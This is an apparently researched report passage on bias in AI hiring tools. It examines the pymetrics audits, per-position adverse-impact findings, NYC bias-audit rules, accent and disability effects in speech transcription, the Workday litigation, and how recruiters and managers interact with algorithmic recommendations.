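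Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked at the company. It paid the full amount to the university as a research grant before the auditors delivered their findings, and the auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results. Wilson has put the contract and budget online in *Algorithm Audits*. These are good safeguards, and nothing in the later evidence suggests that the auditors were wrong about the code.

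The audit's scope was a bigger limitation than its funding. By agreement, Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether the games predict job performance or how the models treat combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine models after release, so they did not test Pymetrics' claim that it rechecked released models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. They showed that the company's pre-release test worked as described on a reference set of players, but not that the models are fair to the people who later apply.

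### The company's pooled results

Pymetrics' own researchers published results for real applicants, covering 60 models that the company had built for 26 employers and about 400,000 candidates in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio compared with white applicants was 0.93 for Black applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants. The average for women compared with men was 0.98.

The Black–white ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10 across models. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8. The company's own figures were therefore compatible with a problem in some jobs, although the averages did not show one.

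BABL AI's 2023 audit for New York City pooled 2022 applications across all employers with a presence in the city. The impact ratio was 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the verdict was "PASS". These calculations left out 200,486 applicants of unknown race and sex, about 31% of the total.

The published tables also contain an apparent error. The table by sex lists 197,821 men, but the table by both race and sex lists 237,416. The selection rates in the two tables agree almost exactly if the labels for men and women are swapped in one of them. Readers therefore can't tell which sex the tool recommended more often.

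### How pooling can hide a gap

Suppose an employer uses one vendor's models for two jobs, each with 200 Black and 200 white applicants.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio | Lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 110 (55%) | 90 (45%) | 0.82 | White |
| Job B | 60 (30%) | 100 (50%) | 0.60 | Black |
| Both jobs pooled | 170 (42.5%) | 190 (47.5%) | 0.89 | Black |

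Job B fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and chance would almost never produce so large a difference (z ≈ 4.1). In the pooled figures, the ratio is well above 0.8 and the difference is no longer statistically significant (z ≈ 1.4). The higher selection rate in job A does not help a Black applicant rejected for job B.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the selection rate is 80% for job C and 30% for job D, with no difference by race within either job. If 100 Black and 300 white applicants apply for job C, and 300 Black and 100 white applicants apply for job D, the pooled rates are 42.5% for Black applicants and 67.5% for white applicants. The pooled ratio is 0.63, although both groups have the same selection rate in each job. A pooled ratio therefore can't show whether a vendor's tool is biased.

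### Results for each position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that did not let it veto the findings.

When the team pooled all the applications, it found no adverse impact, as the company had. It then applied the same test to each position separately, because selection is assessed job by job under the US guidelines. The "flagged" columns in the table show the number of positions where the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

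| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Share of group's applications that went to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
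| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

To limit the false alarms that come with so many tests, the team used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the positions by how unlikely each gap would be under chance alone. The limit on that probability is 0.05 × 1/772 for the least likely gap, 0.05 × 2/772 for the next, and so on. The method finds the last position that falls below its limit and keeps it and all those above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the positions it keeps should be false alarms, or about four of the 82.

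The uncorrected count of 136 is also useful, because an enforcement agency or a plaintiff may investigate a single position, in which case the other 771 tests don't matter.

If Black applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, the models would have recommended 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications. That implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

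The shortfall in recommendations for Black applicants is larger in those 82 positions than in the pooled data, where the 5.8-point gap between Black and white applicants amounts to roughly 9,000 recommendations. The comparison groups differ slightly, but other positions seem to have offset part of the shortfall in the pooled data, as job A does in the example.

Gaps in large positions reach statistical significance more easily, which helps to explain why 10.6% of the positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications.

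Pymetrics' models showed much less adverse impact by sex. The team flagged 17 positions, 1.8% of those tested, for adverse impact against women and one for adverse impact against men. When it combined race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications went to flagged positions, compared with 35% of Black men's. Both figures are higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants, partly because the team compared each group with the best performer among a larger number of groups.

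### The missing race data

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, and applicants could decline to answer. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess anyone's race and tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated theirs. The 10.6% for Black applicants is therefore a share of the 772 positions they could test, fewer than half of the 1,746.

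The team expects its totals to be too low because they leave out some affected applicants and positions. That is probably true of the number of people affected, but the percentage could be too high or too low, because employers that let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those that did not.

The data are also global. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Some flagged positions may therefore not be covered by US law, although the gap still matters to the applicants.

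### Why a model that passed its test could fail in use

Luck in the original test is an unlikely explanation. The reference set had more than 10,000 players, so chance would typically move an impact ratio by only a few hundredths, and the gaps in the flagged positions were far wider.

A more plausible cause is that real applicants differed from the reference set. Suppose a model recommends 75% of experienced workers and 25% of new graduates, whatever their race. In the reference set, half of each racial group are new graduates, so both groups pass at 50% and the ratio of their pass rates is 1. The employer then recruits heavily at historically Black colleges. If three-quarters of its Black applicants are new graduates, compared with a quarter of its white applicants, the pass rates are 37.5% and 62.5% and the ratio is 0.6. The ratio has fallen even though the model has not changed and the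 pre-release test was correct for the people it covered.

Wilson and colleagues had warned that the reference set might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, but they considered the company's later checks a reasonable safeguard. The field data cover four years, so they may include models that pymetrics later replaced. Even so, the data show that many people had already applied to positions with large gaps.

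Dan Jurafsky, one of the paper's authors, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) that the actual cause is unknown. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, his co-author Sarah Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She gives the example of a game in which players pop balloons to show their tolerance for risk. Someone living near the poverty line may treat risk differently from someone who has always been financially comfortable. She adds that the employees who supply the training data may not be diverse.

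Researchers could test these explanations by weighting the reference set to match each position's applicants in country, age and experience. If the gap then appeared in the reference set, the mix of applicants would explain it. If the gap did not appear, they could remove one game at a time to see which ones produced it.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, all of one person's applications may be rejected. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. Of the people who applied to four positions that used pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The figure for those who applied to ten was 4%.

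If each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, only about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The team's own calculation, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also finds far more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. But the result for ten applications comes from only 522 people, so the 4% is about 21 people. About 84% of applicants applied only once.

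Pymetrics' design makes such repetition likely. The company reused each person's game results for 330 days, so someone who applied to several employers within that time did not get a fresh attempt. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, which would give the same person exactly the same score.

People who do badly have more reason to keep applying, so those with ten applications may be an unusual group. To avoid this problem, the team ran a simulation. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But when the team limited the choice to models that had scored similar applicants, a person needed about 25 applications to reduce the chance of failing them all to 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

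It is harder to say whether human recruiters would reject people more independently. The team looked for the same pattern in the large-employer correspondence study by Kline and colleagues and found none. However, that study used fictitious applicants designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and good recruiters at ten companies might all turn down the same weak candidate. The study had no consistently weak candidates, so it could not show this kind of agreement.

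Whatever that comparison shows, sharing a vendor is still a concern. If one set of games misjudges a good applicant, every employer that relies on it may repeat the error, whereas ten recruiters making random errors probably wouldn't all misjudge the same person. The pymetrics data can't show how many of the repeated rejections were errors, because they contain no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job.

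### No human judged the same applicants

The field data show that at least some of pymetrics' models had adverse impact. A model that fails the four-fifths rule may still be less biased than an employer's recruiters, but the data can't show whether this was true of pymetrics' models, because no recruiter assessed the same applicants for the same positions.

Some public accounts make stronger claims than the paper. The researchers' own article for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), states that the tools "increase racial bias". The paper cannot show an increase because it has no comparison with what would have happened without the tools. Bana told Smith, "There is no causal evidence in our paper."

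The article also reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the system "discriminated" against their group. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. For Asian applicants, the figures are 15% of applications and 19% of applicants. Stanford University made the same mistake in its news report, while HR Dive, a trade publication, gave the figures correctly. The word "discriminated" also overstates the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues note that adverse impact may justify an investigation but doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

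Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment (*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, 2026). The data agreement entitled the company to have any corrective steps described in the resulting paper, which describes none.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. It applies to tools that substantially assist or replace a decision on hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have assessed the tool's impact by race and sex no more than a year before the employer uses it. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

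The city's guidance describes a vendor that gives an auditor data from several employers, and the worked example appears to merge all of it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this obscures the differences they found between positions. Pymetrics followed the example, and DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which the drug company Pfizer posted, also draws on data from multiple employers. A job applicant who reads it can't tell how the tool performed for the job they want, or even at Pfizer.

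A "pass" may also mean less than readers expect. BABL AI judged whether pymetrics' testing, management and paperwork met a list of criteria. Under one criterion, the company only has to explain any ratios below 0.8. According to the report, the audit "did not certify" the model as free of bias. Harver nonetheless wrote, in its introduction to a later BABL AI audit of the games, that candidates of both sexes and all backgrounds have "nearly equal chances of advancing".

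BABL AI's November 2025 audit passed another product, the Harver Platform, using only two months of data on fewer than 300 applicants. The highest selection rate, the benchmark for every other racial group, comes from 12 Asian applicants who all passed. Men of two or more races had a ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, but there were only eight of them and the product still passed.

The cut-off in that audit was also very lenient. The platform recommended 92.6% of men and 85.0% of women, a ratio of 0.92, but it turned down women about twice as often as men (15.0% compared with 7.4%). If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a cut-off that half of the men passed would give a ratio of about 0.68 for the same gap in scores. With so few applicants, the gap could be due to chance (z ≈ 1.8), but the sample is also too small to show that the product treats men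 and women alike.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tool only assists a human decision and so falls outside the law, which leaves employers a good deal of discretion on this point. An outsider can't tell these two groups apart. The published audits may also be a favourable sample, because an employer with poor results has more reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

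### Enforcement in the United States and Europe

Local audits matter more now that the federal government is retreating from the standard they use, disparate impact. In 2025, Executive Order 14281 put disparate-impact liability under review. Since then, the Justice Department has called that liability unconstitutional, and the move to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines has begun. Private lawsuits continue, including one cited by HR Dive in which applicants allege that the software company Workday's screening tools discriminated against them.

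The European Union's AI Act instead classes systems for recruiting and evaluating candidates as high-risk by default, and Bommasani and colleagues think that models like pymetrics' probably qualify. Vendors of high-risk systems and employers that use them have to meet compliance requirements. The Act originally scheduled these for 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date.

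### What a more useful audit would measure

An employer can learn more from data on its own applicants than from a vendor's pooled audit. The simplest improvement is to ask the vendor for each group's selection rate and applicant numbers in each position, at the cut-off the employer uses. If a position has too few applicants to judge, the employer could combine it with similar jobs that use the same model, after checking that the same groups have lower selection rates in each job.

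Bana also advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, regardless of the algorithm's recommendation, and track how they do. The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, so a 5% sample would be about 120 people. Their later results would show whether the algorithm was turning away good candidates, and from which groups. If recruiters also rated those 120 applicants without seeing the algorithm's scores, the employer would have a baseline for human judgement, which neither the audits nor the field data provide.

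## Which candidates do the comparisons leave out?

Most comparisons of tools with human judges concern men and women or a few broad racial groups, largely because employers mainly keep records of sex and race. The Uniform Guidelines do not cover age or disability, New York City's law requires audits only by race and sex, and US employers generally can't ask about disabilities before making a job offer. When records are missing, researchers can guess someone's sex or race from a name, though often wrongly, but they can't tell from it whether someone is autistic or has a stammer.

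We can infer little about other groups from a narrower gap between men and women, because developers can only shrink the gaps they measure. HireVue's fitting method, for example, penalises score gaps by race, sex and age. It doesn't protect groups outside the penalty, and they may score lower as a result of it. Suppose a model relies on words that men use more often than women. The penalty reduces the weight on those words and, in turn, increases the weight on the length of an answer. The gap between men and women shrinks, but people who stammer now score lower because they say less in two minutes.

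### How a misheard word can change a score

HireVue's models score transcripts produced by another company's software, Rev.ai, according to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025). In a guide for employers, HireVue says its models do not analyse accent or dialect. But an accent can still affect the score if it causes errors in the transcript. If the software transcribes "I led the night team" as "I let the night team", the model misses a sign of leadership that a human listener would probably have caught.

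Researchers measure such errors with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

HireVue puts Rev.ai's average transcription error rate for English below 10%, about the same as for human transcribers. At a rate of 10%, a 200-word answer contains 20 errors. The average can be below 10% even if some speakers have a much higher rate. For example, if 90% of speakers have a rate of 7% and the other 10% have a rate of 30%, the average is 9.3%.

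*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, none of which were job interviews. In each set, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with standard southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented compared with mainstream US English. The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. For some accents, the error rate rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next, so a vendor that switches to newer software needs to test it again.

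*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) links the errors that four commercial speech-recognition systems make with African American speakers to particular vowel patterns, such as pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently.

The best evidence on whether such errors change interview scores is more reassuring. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, using one human and four automatic methods. They then trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript. The commercial services' accuracy differed significantly between groups in nearly all comparisons by first language, race and sex.

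The team then checked whether gaps between groups were wider or narrower in the models' scores than in the scores they were meant to predict, and whether the models predicted those scores equally well for each group. It found no meaningful bias on either check, possibly because a model draws on hundreds of words, so a few transcription errors make little difference. The result suggests that correcting transcripts may narrow score gaps less than one would expect from the error rates.

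Allison Koenecke of Cornell Tech argued in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that a biased speech model leads to different outcomes even when everyone gets the same model. HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, told Axios that its assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related skills. For the groups that Hickman and colleagues tested, the evidence favours Hudy's position on transcription, but it comes from mock interviews and group averages. A person whose speech the software barely understands could still lose many points.

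Two groups with the same average score can also pass at different rates when the cut-off is strict. If errors erase informative words, the model has less information and gives more people middling scores. Suppose the scores of the group with more errors have the same average but are spread 10% less widely. The impact ratio is 1.0 if half of the other group pass, but about 0.77 if only a tenth do.

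Some candidates may get no score, and a study that compares average scores leaves them out. An old HireVue help page lists a "very strong accent" among the causes of unusable transcripts, and a single unusable answer left the whole interview without a score. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates in one group get no score and the employer rejects them. If half of the scored candidates in each group pass, that group's selection rate is 45% instead of 50%, although its average score looks normal. In 2021, an outside audit advised HireVue to look into possible bias against accents (Fortune, 2021).

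### Accent bias in people and in language models

Human raters also react to accents. Fabris and colleagues cite experiments in which US interview judges preferred standard American accents to international ones, but they give no figure for this preference. Hickman and colleagues' result covers what a model adds to existing scores, not any bias already in them. It is therefore unclear whether accents disadvantage candidates more with recruiters or with tools. Researchers could test this by having an actor record the same answers in two accents, then giving both versions to recruiters and to the tool. Any consistent gap between the versions would come from the accent.

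Transcription errors can affect human judgement too. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), viewers gave speakers and their talks lower ratings when the subtitles contained errors. Ratings fell by the same amount for standard and non-standard accents, but software makes more errors with non-standard accents, so those speakers would lose more overall. Recruiters who watch interviews with automatic captions might react the same way.

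Even a perfect transcript would preserve some differences in how people speak. *Invisible Filters* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored anonymised interview transcripts from India lower than British ones on all four qualities it rated. The two sets of answers came from different people, so some of the gap could reflect what they said. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that every language model it tested was biased against hedged answers, such as those beginning with "I think". About half of the models showed no significant bias when answers contained written markers of an accent. Both studies used models that are now old.

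Tools that process sound directly don't rely on a transcript, but they can respond to how a candidate speaks as well as what they say. HireVue's separate AI Interviewer, for example, can score pronunciation as part of an English test. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found only small differences in how well speech models responded to different accents, but it did not test hiring.

### Disability and neurodivergence

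Hiring studies rarely examine neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, as a separate group. Hilliard's doctoral thesis, *Fairness and bias in algorithmic recruitment tools* (2024), reports six studies using two commercial assessments. Neurodivergent test-takers generally had a worse experience than others, but an image-based personality test showed promise for narrowing that difference. Hilliard also found that well-trained scoring algorithms worked for neurodivergent people without producing biased outcomes. Hilliard worked at Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems.

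The six studies compare test formats and scoring methods, not algorithms with human interviewers, so they can't show whether an autistic applicant would do better with one of these tools than with a recruiter. The ACLU objects to the traits that Aon's personality test measures, and accurate scoring wouldn't answer that objection. Evidence on human interviewers is also limited, because the small advantage for disabled applicants in structured interviews came from three laboratory studies.

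Average scores are unreliable for small groups of candidates. If 1% of the 2,404 applications for an average pymetrics position came from people with a speech disorder, that would be 24 applications. The margin of error on their average score would be about 0.4 standard deviations either way, so a serious disadvantage could easily go unnoticed.

Collecting more data would not fully solve the problem, because people with the same diagnosis can have different needs. Dysarthria, a group of disorders that impair control of the muscles used for speech, can make speech slow, slurred or nasal. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites earlier studies in which word error rates often exceeded 30% for moderate cases and 60% for severe ones. In one earlier study, adapting the software to the individual speaker cut errors by about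 37%. The same reduction would still leave a 60% error rate at about 38%.

A good average score for disabled applicants doesn't help a candidate whose speech the software transcribes wrongly. The employer has to change the procedure for that person, for example by accepting written answers or using a human transcriber, which US law calls a reasonable accommodation. HireVue offers alternative assessments, and candidates can opt out of AI scoring and have a recruiter rate their answers on the same scale. But candidates have to realise in advance that the software may transcribe their speech wrongly, and some may not want to disclose a disability.

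In March 2025, the ACLU of Colorado and other groups filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit with state and federal civil rights agencies. They filed it on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit. They allege that she had to take a HireVue video interview for a promotion, that Intuit refused her request for human captioning, and that she was later advised to practise "active listening". Intuit called the allegations meritless and said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue also rejected the complaint, saying that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment in the interview. If so, the complaint concerns access to the interview rather than algorithmic scoring.

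### Combinations of traits

Small numbers are an even greater problem when comparisons combine traits. Suppose 12% of a position's 2,404 applicants are Black, half are women, 20% are over 40 and 5% are disabled. If these traits are unrelated, about 29 applicants are Black women over 40, and only one or two of them are disabled.

A gain for women as a whole may also go entirely to one group of women. Suppose an employer selects 50% of men and 40% of women, and 80% of the women are white and 20% are Black. A new tool raises the selection rate for white women to 50% but leaves the rate for Black women at 40%. The overall rate for women rises to 48%, and their impact ratio improves from 0.80 to 0.96. Some audits combine race and sex, but adding age or disability quickly leaves too few people in each group to analyse.

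### Age

Average age gaps were small both in callbacks from large US employers and in HireVue's interview scores. In HireVue's latest study of raters, 85% of the candidates were under 40.

A single category for everyone over 40 can hide a large gap for the oldest applicants. Suppose 80% of the people in this category are in their forties and score as well as younger applicants, while the other 20% are over 60 and score 0.40 standard deviations lower. The average gap for the category is 0.08 standard deviations. If a tenth of younger applicants pass, the impact ratio is about 0.89 for the whole category but only 0.46 for people over 60.

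Courts have not yet settled whether screening software discriminates by age. In the main US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 positions (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

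In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which meant other applicants could be notified and join. More than 15,000 have joined. The decision was procedural, not a finding of discrimination. In June 2026, the court refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* (Morgan, 2026) reports that claims under California's employment discrimination law can also proceed. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called it "odd" for Workday, a California company, to argue that the state's civil rights laws did not apply.

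Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the age collective and to reject wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

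That last argument shows a rejection alone is not evidence of algorithmic bias. But people who join such a case have usually been rejected, so their accounts would look similar even if the software had raised the rejection rate. A proper test would compare older and younger applicants' selection rates with and without the features. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case contain no ages. Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

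## Do gains in scoring reach the people who are hired?

A fairer score helps applicants only if it changes who gets the job. Between the score and the offer, some applicants drop out, recruiters decide how to use the results, and hiring managers hold their own interviews. Any of these stages can erase a gain in fairness or add to it.

### From invitation to offer

A group's chance of an offer is the product of its chances at each stage:

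offer rate = share who complete the assessment × share of those who reach the shortlist × share of those who pass the final interview

In this invented example, an employer invites 1,000 men and 1,000 women and makes offers to a quarter of the people it shortlists.

| | Recruiters read résumés | Tool, with its shortlist unchanged | Tool, with recruiters dropping a tenth of the women |
|---|---|---|---|
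| Men and women assessed | 1,000 and 1,000 | 500 and 440 | 500 and 440 |
| Shortlisted | 200 and 160 | 200 and 176 | 200 and 158 |
| Offered a job | 50 and 40 | 50 and 44 | 50 and 40 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The tool shortlists 40% of the men and 40% of the women who complete its assessment, so its impact ratio is 1. But fewer women complete it, as Avery and colleagues found with recorded interviews, and the ratio for offers is only 0.88. If recruiters then reject one in ten of the shortlisted women, the gain disappears.

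The final interview can also undo a change to the shortlist. Suppose ten men and six women score above a tool's cut-off of 80, and the employer adds four women who scored between 70 and 80. If the hiring manager looks for the same qualities the tool measures, those four women are the most likely to be rejected, and the employer hires almost the same people as before. If the manager looks for something the tool doesn't measure, the four women have about the same chance of being hired as anyone else on the shortlist.

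Recruiters can't reconsider applicants who are left off the shortlist they see. Bommasani and colleagues found that when employers share a vendor, the same person may be missing from several shortlists.

### Managers who overrule a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happens when managers depart from a test's advice. Their data cover about 266,000 hires at 15 companies, all for the same kind of low-skilled service job. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they chose.

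The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the team could compare locations that had it with locations that did not have it yet. Employees hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This matters to employers because half of those who leave jobs in this business do so within 99 days.

The team then measured how often each of 445 managers hired someone with a worse rating ahead of someone with a better one:

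exception rate = exceptions made ÷ exceptions possible

Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of four greens, which counts as four exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 18 exceptions, the most possible, because each would have been hired ahead of six greens. The manager's exception rate is 4/18, or 22%, which matches the average in the study.

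Managers whose exception rate (how much they overruled the test) was one standard deviation, or about 10 percentage points, above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The test also helped less at locations where managers overruled it more. It lengthened employment by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by about 9% at a location with a rate one standard deviation higher.

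Managers might have had good reasons for their exceptions, and Hoffman and colleagues checked several:

- The managers could have been choosing more productive people who happened to leave sooner. Output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, was no higher under managers who made more exceptions.
- Green applicants could have turned down offers, which the data don't record. The result held when the team kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs.
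- Managers could have spotted strengths that the test missed. But green and yellow applicants whom managers first passed over for a red one, and hired later, stayed 14% and 12% longer than the red one did.

Managers were not randomly assigned to overrule the test, so unrecorded differences between them could have affected the results. The study also uses "bias" for any preference or mistake that leads to worse hires, and it gives no results by race or sex. It shows that managers who overrule a test can undo its gain in prediction, but whether they also undo a gain in fairness depends on whom they prefer.

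### Recruiters who drop people from a balanced list

*After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compares traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, using job applications and employment records from when the company was changing over. The company had hoped for a more diverse workforce, but diversity fell. The main cause was how recruiters and the algorithm interacted, not bias in the algorithm.

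Most of the jobs were at checkouts and in warehouses. Applicants answered questions about the job's requirements, took a personality test and sometimes took a problem-solving test. An algorithm then gave recruiters a list of qualified candidates. In an interview for Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, Bursell said that people with non-European-sounding names did no worse on the tests and appeared on the list in proportion to their numbers. Recruiters then rejected a disproportionate share of them, but invited women to interviews in proportion to their share of the list.

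An audit of the algorithm alone would have found nothing wrong. The employer would have seen the problem only by comparing the list with the people its recruiters invited.

The study doesn't establish why recruiters behaved differently with a ready-made list. Bursell suggests that they may create diversity in their own way when they control the whole process. Another possibility is that names count for more when everyone on the list has met the requirements, because recruiters have few job-related reasons to choose between them. The company could test this by hiding the names on a random half of its lists.

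### People who follow a biased recommendation

The opposite problem arises when recruiters trust a tool too much. In Wilson, Sim and colleagues' (2025) University of Washington experiment with simulated AI, people followed the biased recommendations in up to 90% of cases. That figure is a maximum and doesn't measure how often real tools mislead recruiters. Still, the experiment shows that having a person make the final choice is a weak safeguard against a biased tool.

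Human review may still have other benefits. Zhao and Wei describe two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed an AI's decision to reject them. But applicants can appreciate a review even if it rarely changes the result.

### Recruiters and AI together at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers' study of the Danish job portal Jobindex gives a more favourable picture of people and AI working together. It covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, for which recruiters contacted about 1.3 million candidates. For each job, an AI system recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could view or skip these recommendations before searching the database themselves.

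Each ratio in the table is the share of women chosen divided by the share of men chosen, among candidates with an available CV. For the AI alone, the chosen candidates are its top n for each job, where n is the number the recruiter contacted.

| Who chose | Jobs | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at them, all contacts | 37,070 | 0.85 |
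| The same recruiters, contacts from the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from their own later searches | 37,070 | 0.88 |

The combination had the most equal result, but its lead over recruiters working alone was small. Kaya and Bogers give the difference as 0.063 in their text, although the averages they report differ by only 0.041.

Differences between the jobs could explain a lead of that size, because recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the AI's recommendations. The AI listed its 100 candidates before the recruiter made this choice, so its lists show whether the two sets of jobs differed. The ratio for the full lists was 0.659 for jobs where recruiters looked and 0.642 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.61 where they didn't. The jobs where recruiters looked therefore already had a ratio about 0.05 higher before anyone chose a candidate.

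A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted from its list had a ratio of 0.79. Human review therefore narrowed the gap compared with contacting the AI's top candidates automatically. Candidates responded positively about as often when the selection was more equal, so there was no sign that recruiters were contacting less suitable people.

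The reason for the improvement is unclear. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse selection, but the search results hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. Recruiters may instead have valued experience or skills that the AI underrated and that more women had.

The ratios also don't show how equally qualified men and women fared, because they compare the people contacted with everyone in the database. If half the vacancies were for electricians, recruiters would contact more men even if they treated male and female electricians alike. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. About 15% of the people its recruiters contacted responded positively, and 71% did not respond.

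### AI that conducts the interview

Two teams have followed applicants further, in experiments where AI talked to candidates and people made the final decision. In the larger experiment, Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. From March to June 2025, the company randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two, and 78% chose the AI.

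Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter used the interview and the test results to decide whether to make an offer.

| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
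| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

Chance would rarely produce differences this large. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still in the job a month later, so the AI's advantage in retention came from getting more people into jobs. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

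The AI interviews were more thorough. Half of them covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and human interviewers were much more likely to end a conversation early because an applicant seemed unsuitable. However, 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems.

The AI interviews also separated interviewing from assessment. Recruiters assessed the applicants they had interviewed, but after an AI interview they assessed someone they had never spoken to. This separation may account for some of the increase in offers. An employer could test this by having one recruiter conduct the interview and another assess the recording.

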